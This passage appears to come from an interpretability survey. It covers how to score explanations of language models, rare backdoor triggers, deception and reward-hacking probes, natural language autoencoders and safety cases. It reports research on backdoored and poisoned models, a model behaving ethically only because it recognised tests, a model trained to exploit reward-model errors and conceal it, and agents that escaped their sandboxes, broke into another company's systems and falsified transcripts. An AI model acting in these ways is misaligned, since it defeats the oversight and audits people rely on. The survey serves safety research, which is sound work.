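Filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own rerun. The two- to threefold improvement they describe compares their filtered result with the originally reported one. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features do badly, whereas the scores for other methods cover all the concepts. The approach clearly helps, but asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well.

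Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output helps avoid features that do nothing, but the chosen features can still have unintended effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* repeats its experiment with features chosen this way in an appendix. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

Statistics that don't involve interventions can still help with the search. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four language models and tried to predict them from properties such as how close a feature's direction lies to others. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured number of later features disturbed by steering was between 0.38 and 0.63. On Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to have the smallest side effects caused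 about a quarter less disturbance, relative to the size of their effect, than those predicted to have the largest. But the best predictor differed between models, and Duan had to fit the predictions to measured interventions in each one.

Mutual information can also guide the choice of what to change. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) calculates how many bits a feature's firing gives about which of two datasets a text came from. If a feature fires on 90% of one dataset and 10% of the other, and a text is equally likely to come from either, its firing gives 0.53 bits. The paper then uses the SAE's weights to estimate which change to the activations would make the firing rates resemble those of the target dataset.

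The test was to make Llama 3.1 8B ask a particular type of question, such as one about alternatives, without mentioning the type in the prompt. At the best setting, over 90% of the questions were of the intended type for four of the seven types, about 70% for two others, and about 60% for the last. Very strong steering made the questions less fluent. Bits helped design the intervention, but only the generated questions showed whether it worked. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives a reason to check the output. It reports that adding more of the features that statistical methods ranked highest didn't consistently improve steering, and past some point could make it worse.

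### What interventions leave open

An intervention can separate the effects of the complaint and the star rating, which no amount of passive data with the same correlation could do. It shows that changing a feature changes the output under the test conditions. The model may not rely on that feature in normal use, especially if the effect appears only at extreme values.

A null result is also ambiguous, because networks can store the same information in more than one place. Suppose two features hold the same bit, and the model answers yes if either is on. Switching off one changes nothing, but switching off both changes every yes to no. Someone who tested the features separately would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use them.

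*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of unintended damage and found that this damage generally grew as steering expressed the target concept more strongly. No method that changes activations had a better overall trade-off between the two than prompting. A single success rate doesn't capture this trade-off, so a useful test has to vary the steering strength and measure what should have stayed the same.

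*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such a test on clinical concepts. The test changes the features most closely aligned with a concept, compares the effect on that concept with the effect on other concepts, and subtracts the difference that changing random features would produce. The result can distinguish a concept that someone can steer selectively from one that the model encodes only mixed with others.

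Even then, the result covers only the behaviors on the list. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each behavior affects every other one, and notes that a side effect can show up only if the affected behavior has a chance to appear. If steering a model toward politeness also made it more willing to help with dangerous requests, a test with only harmless questions would not detect the change.

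## Can a high score coexist with dangerous behavior on rare or new inputs?

A test that measures the right behavior can still miss it if only rare inputs trigger it. Mutual information is an average over the test inputs, so what a model does on one input in a million hardly affects it.

Suppose a model answers yes (1) or no (0), and let A be the answer it would normally give, with both equally likely. If the question contains a certain trigger phrase, the model gives the opposite answer. Let T be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger appears with probability p, independently of A, so the output is Y = A xor T. An explanation of the model reports A and leaves out the trigger.

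Someone who knows A is unsure of the answer only because they don't know whether the trigger was present, so

H(Y|E) = h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever p is, so H(Y) = 1 bit and the score is 1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If p is one in a million, the first term of h(p) is about 0.0000199 bits and the second is about 0.0000014. The missing information is therefore about 0.00002 bits, and the score is about 0.99998.

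| How often the trigger appears in the test | Missing bits | Score | Errors by someone who takes A as the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input in a million | 0.00002 | 0.99998 | 0.0001% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 0.01% |
| One in 100 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1% |
| Half of all inputs | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Every input | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The model and the explanation are the same in every row, and only the test inputs differ. In the last row the score returns to 1, because someone who knows A can reverse it to get the answer.

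Models with more possible outputs have the same problem. A model's behavior on a fraction p of its inputs can add at most h(p) + p log₂ k bits to the information missing on the rest, where k is the number of possible outputs. If a model chooses its next token from 50,000 options and p is one in a million, this limit is less than 0.00004 bits.

Security researchers faced a similar problem when measuring how much a system reveals about a secret. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) argues that mutual information, which gives the average number of bits leaked, suits a channel that people use many times but not an attacker who sees a single output. According to *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018), a stricter measure called maximal leakage takes into account which inputs are possible but not how likely each one is.

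Maximal leakage doesn't help here because it still depends on how often the trigger appears, even though it ignores how often A is yes. For a bit that flips with probability p (up to ½), it equals log₂(2(1 − p)), which is 0.999999 bits for the one-in-a-million trigger and 0 when the trigger appears half the time.

### What random tests can miss

If an auditor draws 10,000 inputs at random, the chance of including the one-in-a-million trigger at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of audits, A matches every answer and the estimated score is exactly 1. A better estimator wouldn't change this, because the sample contains no information about the trigger.

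A clean result limits how common failures can be. If the failure rate is p, the probability that all N tests pass is about e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN = 3. After N tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/N. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, which is 300 times the trigger's true rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

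The limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Someone who knows the trigger can put it in every question.

### Models with trained triggers

Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave this way by planting backdoors, which are hidden links between a trigger and a behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the planted behavior took hold equally well at every size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models with a backdoor showed the planted behavior on 0.0% of the ordinary prompts in one test and were as capable as models without a backdoor. These experiments show that models can have such behavior, but not how often it arises when nobody plants it.

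In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for the backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models. The backdoor is harmless: after certain fixed trigger phrases, the models continue an English text in French or German. The team trained one group of SAEs on ordinary data, in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and another on data in which about 1% did. The results below are for one layer of the eight-billion-parameter model.

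| Language | Examples with a trigger | Median detection score (F1) | Largest drop in switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.02% | 0.32 | 38 points |
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 79 points |
| German | 0.02% | 0.70 | 2 points |
| German | 1% | 1.00 | 92 points |

The F1 score is 1 if an SAE's best feature fires on all the triggered prompts and no others. The last column shows how many percentage points the rate of language switching fell when the team turned off the selected features. Both measures were much better when the trigger appeared more often in the SAE's training data.

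Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without any triggers, to approximate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the phrase. Some features still detected triggered prompts well, and amplifying others made the model switch to French or German on over 90% of ordinary prompts. But in the runs where this worked, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, with no features changed, cut the rate of switching on triggered prompts to 16% for French and 0% for German. The reconstruction had lost most or all of the backdoor, and a score computed on ordinary text would barely reflect that loss.

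At a later layer, the reconstruction kept the backdoor. Turning off features reduced French switching from 75% to 39% and German switching from 92% to 39%. A real auditor would find this harder, because the team used triggered prompts to choose the features.

### Explanations on new kinds of input

Explanations can also fail on inputs that merely differ from those used to build them. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers that worked on balanced parentheses and code completion. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of data. Sometimes only the original handled the new data correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did.

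*FaithfulSAE* (2025) found that SAEs trained on web text were unstable in how faithfully they represented a model across datasets. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. A model's activations vary mainly along certain directions, and a new kind of text changes those directions, but the SAE's features still follow the old ones. The team proves that the avoidable part of one kind of reconstruction error grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of directions.

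Their repair rotates the features toward the new directions and then refits them, using about 2,000 activations from the new text. They tested it on GPT-2 with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. On prompts meant to provoke false statements, removing the 32 most important features had a normalized effect on the model's output of 0.74 before the repair and 0.96 after it, so the repaired features accounted for more of what the model did.

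But the geometry can't be the whole reason, because rotation alone closed the distance completely and still lowered the effect to 0.44. The repair also needs a sample of the new inputs, and a sample of 2,000 has only about a 0.2% chance of including a trigger that appears in one input per million.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. The models' internal structure on familiar strings predicted which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones, even when their implementation of the rule didn't rely on that structure. This is encouraging for changes in behavior that follow a systematic rule, but an arbitrary trigger may leave no such sign on familiar inputs.

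### Choosing harder test inputs

One remedy is to give rare inputs more weight in the average, but an evaluator can only do this for a trigger they know about. In the example above, a test with the trigger in half the inputs lowers the score from 0.99998 to 0. Researchers already do something similar when they know the factors. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains on data with correlated factors but computes its scores on uncorrelated data, so that the correlations don't distort the scores.

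Another approach is to search for the inputs on which an explanation does worst. Faithfulness scores for circuits are normally averages too, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines them as an expected value over the inputs of a task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. This can expose failures that an average hides, and the paper argues that the worst cases also show researchers what to fix. But the search only covers a given set of inputs, and the explanation may do much worse on inputs outside it.

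Researchers can also report results for the worst subgroup. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) advises checking how well an explanation predicts the model for each group of people, and *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) reports the largest gap between any group and the average. If we group the inputs in our example by whether they contain the trigger, reading A as the answer is 100% accurate in one group and 0% accurate in the other.

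Even this would not show up in a score in bits, because A determines the answer within each group, so both groups score 1. Subgroup tests therefore need a fixed rule for turning the explanation into a prediction, as well as a group label for each input.

Averaging over factors can hide problems in the same way. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), models entangled two factors that were correlated in the training data, but the usual scores showed no clear trend as the correlation increased. DCI revealed the entanglement when the researchers computed it for those two factors alone.

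### Estimating very small probabilities

If a behavior is too rare to sample, researchers can try to estimate its probability by other means. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) split a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event might have six stages, with a tenth of the remaining cases surviving each one. Their method scores activations by how close they come to producing a chosen token, keeps the closest, makes varied copies of them and repeats. They tested it on transformers with one to four layers, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

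The method needs a stated input distribution and a named output. It also samples activations from a fitted approximation, so some extreme samples may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not a safety certification. I think an all-or-nothing trigger may also leave no near misses for such a method to build on.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare answers to a fixed question. With 313 harmful requests, the single most likely response of Llama 3.1 8B was harmful for 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random responses to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. To avoid so much sampling, the team steered the model into an unsafe version and corrected for the change:

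estimated risk = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × harm(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the original and unsafe versions, and harm(x) is 1 if a judge model considers x harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original has a weight of 1/1,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

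Estimating the risk of rare dangerous behavior requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge and the right questions. Rewording one request raised the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%, so a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence of low risk for another, especially one with an unknown trigger.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare behaviors from a small set of test questions. They calculate how likely each question is to produce a given behavior, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend the line to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

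This assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the later ones and that risk increases smoothly from one question to the next. A trigger can make the probability jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the ten riskiest questions without the trigger would probably give no warning.

Some researchers hope to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks with random weights. It describes trained networks and networks designed by an adversary as open problems that will probably require information about how the network was produced.

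### Scoring the dangerous behavior separately

A rare behavior has little effect on the average because the score covers the whole output. We can instead score the explanation against a variable D, which is 1 when the model reverses its answer and 0 otherwise. In the example, D equals T, so A carries no information about D and the explanation scores 0, however rare the trigger is. An explanation that reports both A and T scores 1.

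This solves the averaging problem, but someone has to define D and find examples of it. In a sample without the trigger, D is always 0 and has no entropy, so the score is undefined (0 divided by 0).

Deception probes show how well this approach works today. Researchers usually grade them by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random deceptive case above a random honest one. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score on two new datasets combined was 0.722. Most probes did very well on the new dataset where deception depended on instructions, as in training. They did much worse on the role-playing dataset, where deception depended on the content of the answer.

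*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general probe improved the score by 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by up to 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the best probes after seeing the results. The paper concludes that organizations should decide which threats they care about and use a probe for each.

A high score can coexist with poor detection when false alarms must be rare. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 0.979 at recognizing when AI agents falsified something, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the falsifications. At that rate, a million neutral turns would still produce 10,000 false alarms.

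*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, because its probes worked well in settings very different from their training data. But it warns that if a model misbehaves only when a malicious persona is active, probing the model at other times may find nothing.

### Unknown triggers

Ruling out an unknown trigger would require an argument that covers every input. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) shows formally that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can't give a worst-case guarantee if its behavior may depend on a hidden condition. The paper recommends combining such tests with other measures, including inspection of the model's internals.

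Inspecting a model can also fail to reveal a backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues for one simple family of models. If a cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient procedure can tell a model with a certain backdoor from a clean one, even with access to every weight and all the training data. The proof covers a backdoor deliberately built into models of that family, not language models in general.

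Backdoors planted through the labels of training examples don't have this protection, according to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). An auditor can in principle reconstruct their triggers by learning from examples, but only with a representative set of inputs that contain the trigger.

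## What do safety claims about understanding a model rest on today?

In fields such as nuclear power, engineers often have to present a safety case before they can operate a system. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this overall claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its software and has to argue that the agent won't secretly weaken security. Studying the model's internals could support four different claims:

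- The explanation predicts ordinary outputs. Someone who has only the explanation can tell what the agent will do on typical tasks.
- The company's methods would detect a named dangerous property if the agent had it. If the agent set out to plant a security hole, a monitor would flag it.
- No other mechanism produces the behavior. The agent writes safe code for the reasons in the explanation, and no second process can take over.
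- All this will hold in deployment, where tasks may differ from the tests.

These claims need different evidence. A sample of ordinary tasks is enough to test prediction, and a score such as I(E;Y)/H(Y) summarizes the result. Testing detection requires cases where the property is known to be present, because a monitor that never raises an alarm makes no mistakes on harmless agents. Ruling out other mechanisms requires an argument about the whole network or every input. The claim about deployment depends partly on whether the model acts differently when it recognizes a test.

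### What developers and evaluators do now

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while work on tools that translate activations into text has gone better. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

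The team also made the change because the usual ways of catching misbehavior work less well if a model can reason without writing. Developers mostly look for misbehavior in a model's outputs and in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

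Even a limited interpretability tool can help check a safety claim, as it did for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction linked to test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness, or lower, because side effects of steering could have caused some of the 8%. Either way, the original 0% was no longer good evidence of safety.

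Outside investigators have sometimes had much less to work with. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the reports, describes the investigators' evidence as about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, plus a message board. The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts. METR found successful small-scale falsification in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but couldn't rule out having missed better attempts.

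Henry also searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report doesn't contain them either. A word search can't establish that nobody looked at the activations, but METR wrote that it couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI says that if its current monitor of written reasoning had been running, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. The incident is therefore weak evidence against monitoring text, but it shows that an investigation can end up depending on text that the agents had a motive to alter.

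Probes can monitor activations with less computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. A model is reward hacking when it games its grading instead of doing the task properly. Such a probe can support a claim about detecting this one behavior. As with the deception probes discussed earlier, the claim is only as strong as the probe's detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

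### How to grade a text about an activation

The best-documented translation tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two models, both made from the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation vector, h, in place of a word in its prompt. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
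2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates, and it adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always output the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Before this training, both models train on summaries written by Claude, which typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

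FVE is a fraction of variance, not a number of bits. Explaining 70% of the variance of a single Gaussian number takes at least ½ log₂(1/0.3) = 0.87 bits. But an activation vector has thousands of numbers, which vary by different amounts and depend on one another, so no general rule converts its FVE into bits.

FVE also has a different target, since it measures how well a text recovers an internal state, not the model's output. It weights each direction in the activations by its variance, so a small but important signal hardly affects it. If a feature for deception accounted for 0.1% of the variance, omitting it from the text would lower the score by at most 0.001.

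### Does better reconstruction mean a truer description?

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or readable. If the verbalizer always wrote "Spain" for Portugal and "Portugal" for Spain, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back, and the FVE would stay the same. In some early runs without the practice on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. These changes should destroy a code hidden in the exact wording, but the FVE dropped only slightly. Shortening a description to two or three sentences lowered it much more, as expected when information is lost. The reconstruction therefore seems to depend mostly on the text's readable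 meaning. This test wouldn't detect a consistent swap like the one between Spain and Portugal, because a paraphrase preserves it.

The team also ran five tests in which they knew something the activations should contain. For NLAs built on three Claude models, results improved as training raised the FVE, though some gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. It had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support using FVE to rank NLAs across models.

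False statements were common, and their rate stayed about the same as FVE rose. Descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true statements from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether a single statement was true. Statements that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true, so the team gives those more weight.

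All these checks concern statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Nobody has a similar record of what the model was thinking. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could use clues in an activation to draw a conclusion that the original model never drew. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because it limits how much information the description contains, not how explicit that information is.

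### Does the model think it is being tested?

The most useful application so far may be detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it, which matters for any claim that test results will hold in deployment. In one Anthropic test, a model is given information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

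Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each token. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

They then changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test:

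- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on ten of the evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.
- They steered the model toward or away from awareness of testing. The measured rate rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

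The 5% threshold comes from a small control group, in which two of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware. With a sample that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, which makes them less worrying as false alarms. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a larger and more convincing difference, with rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real conversations with Claude.

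These percentages don't measure the model's own degree of belief. Grading 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 could raise them but not lower them. On the blackmail test, the method also found awareness less often than the model stated it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the short passage containing the statement. The team recommends using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

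### Auditing a model with a planted motive

A blind audit directly tests whether an auditor can detect a hidden property. Researchers train a model to have the property, and the auditor has to find it without being told what it is. The NLA team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

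The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no knowledge of the paper about this model. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in its grading, not just list the habits. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

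Some details weaken the comparison. The team added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from model internals, which probably helped agents with NLAs most. Two of the researchers checked the rules against 22 reports, then used the same rules for all the runs. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described particular biases but never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the fictional paper, they usually found the paper quickly, and the NLA didn't help.

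A success rate of 15% makes a positive finding useful, because researchers can follow it up with other methods. A clean result is much less informative. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive of this kind, and the audit finds such a motive 15% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. After a clean audit, the chance is

0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 8.6%

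Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 2%. But audits that use the same NLA at the same layer aren't independent, since they all miss whatever that layer doesn't reveal.

Audits can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron before and after further training and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviors in open models. They also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. These models do worse on hazardous questions, so a test of outputs suggests that the training worked. Explaining the bad answers as a loss of knowledge would predict the outputs well but be wrong about the mechanism.

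### Proofs built from explanations

Audits test a sample of models and inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed turning mechanistic explanations into such proofs. They worked with small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

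An explanation can shorten the proof. If the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it, the proof can calculate, for each possible largest number, the most attention that smaller numbers could receive. If the network would still output the largest number in that case, the proof has covered many inputs at once. Because these estimates assume the worst case, the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds, and found that a more faithful understanding of a network led to a guarantee closer to its real accuracy.

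This method grades an explanation by what it helps to prove. Because the computer checks the model's actual weights, a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. A copy of the model's answer doesn't help with the proof, even though its completeness score is 1.

A proven accuracy of 95% is an average, so the model could still fail on up to 840,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a rare trigger could be among them. Scale is a bigger problem for the method. Trained weights contain many small irregularities that no explanation covers, and the proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way. In a large network, this would make the guarantee worthless. Wilson Wu and colleagues later applied the approach to networks that combine two permutations of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy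 for 45% of the networks. Claims about language models are also hard to prove because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

### Is partial understanding enough?

Nanda and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. The case for this approach is strongest when the goal is to find a fault. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the NLA's descriptions well before the model wrote in it, as if the model had inferred that it was the user's native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the hypothesis, so the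 errors in the descriptions didn't matter.

Partial understanding supports a claim that something is absent much less strongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a backdoor can't describe its trigger, even if other methods can detect it. An NLA might then produce fluent, mostly accurate descriptions that never mention the trigger. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains more broadly that much of AI safety research no longer aims to solve misalignment, though the comment is mainly about other parts of the field.

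Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks near-complete understanding is more attainable than most of the field believes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and advises against relying on a single score.

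If these estimates hold up, looking for unexpected mechanisms would be far easier. But a neuron with a clear meaning isn't necessarily a good detector. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. And in a network with a million neuron poles, 2% to 4% would still be 20,000 to 40,000 poles that nobody understands. In Yavuz's experiments, 12 poles were often enough to change a smaller model's answer.
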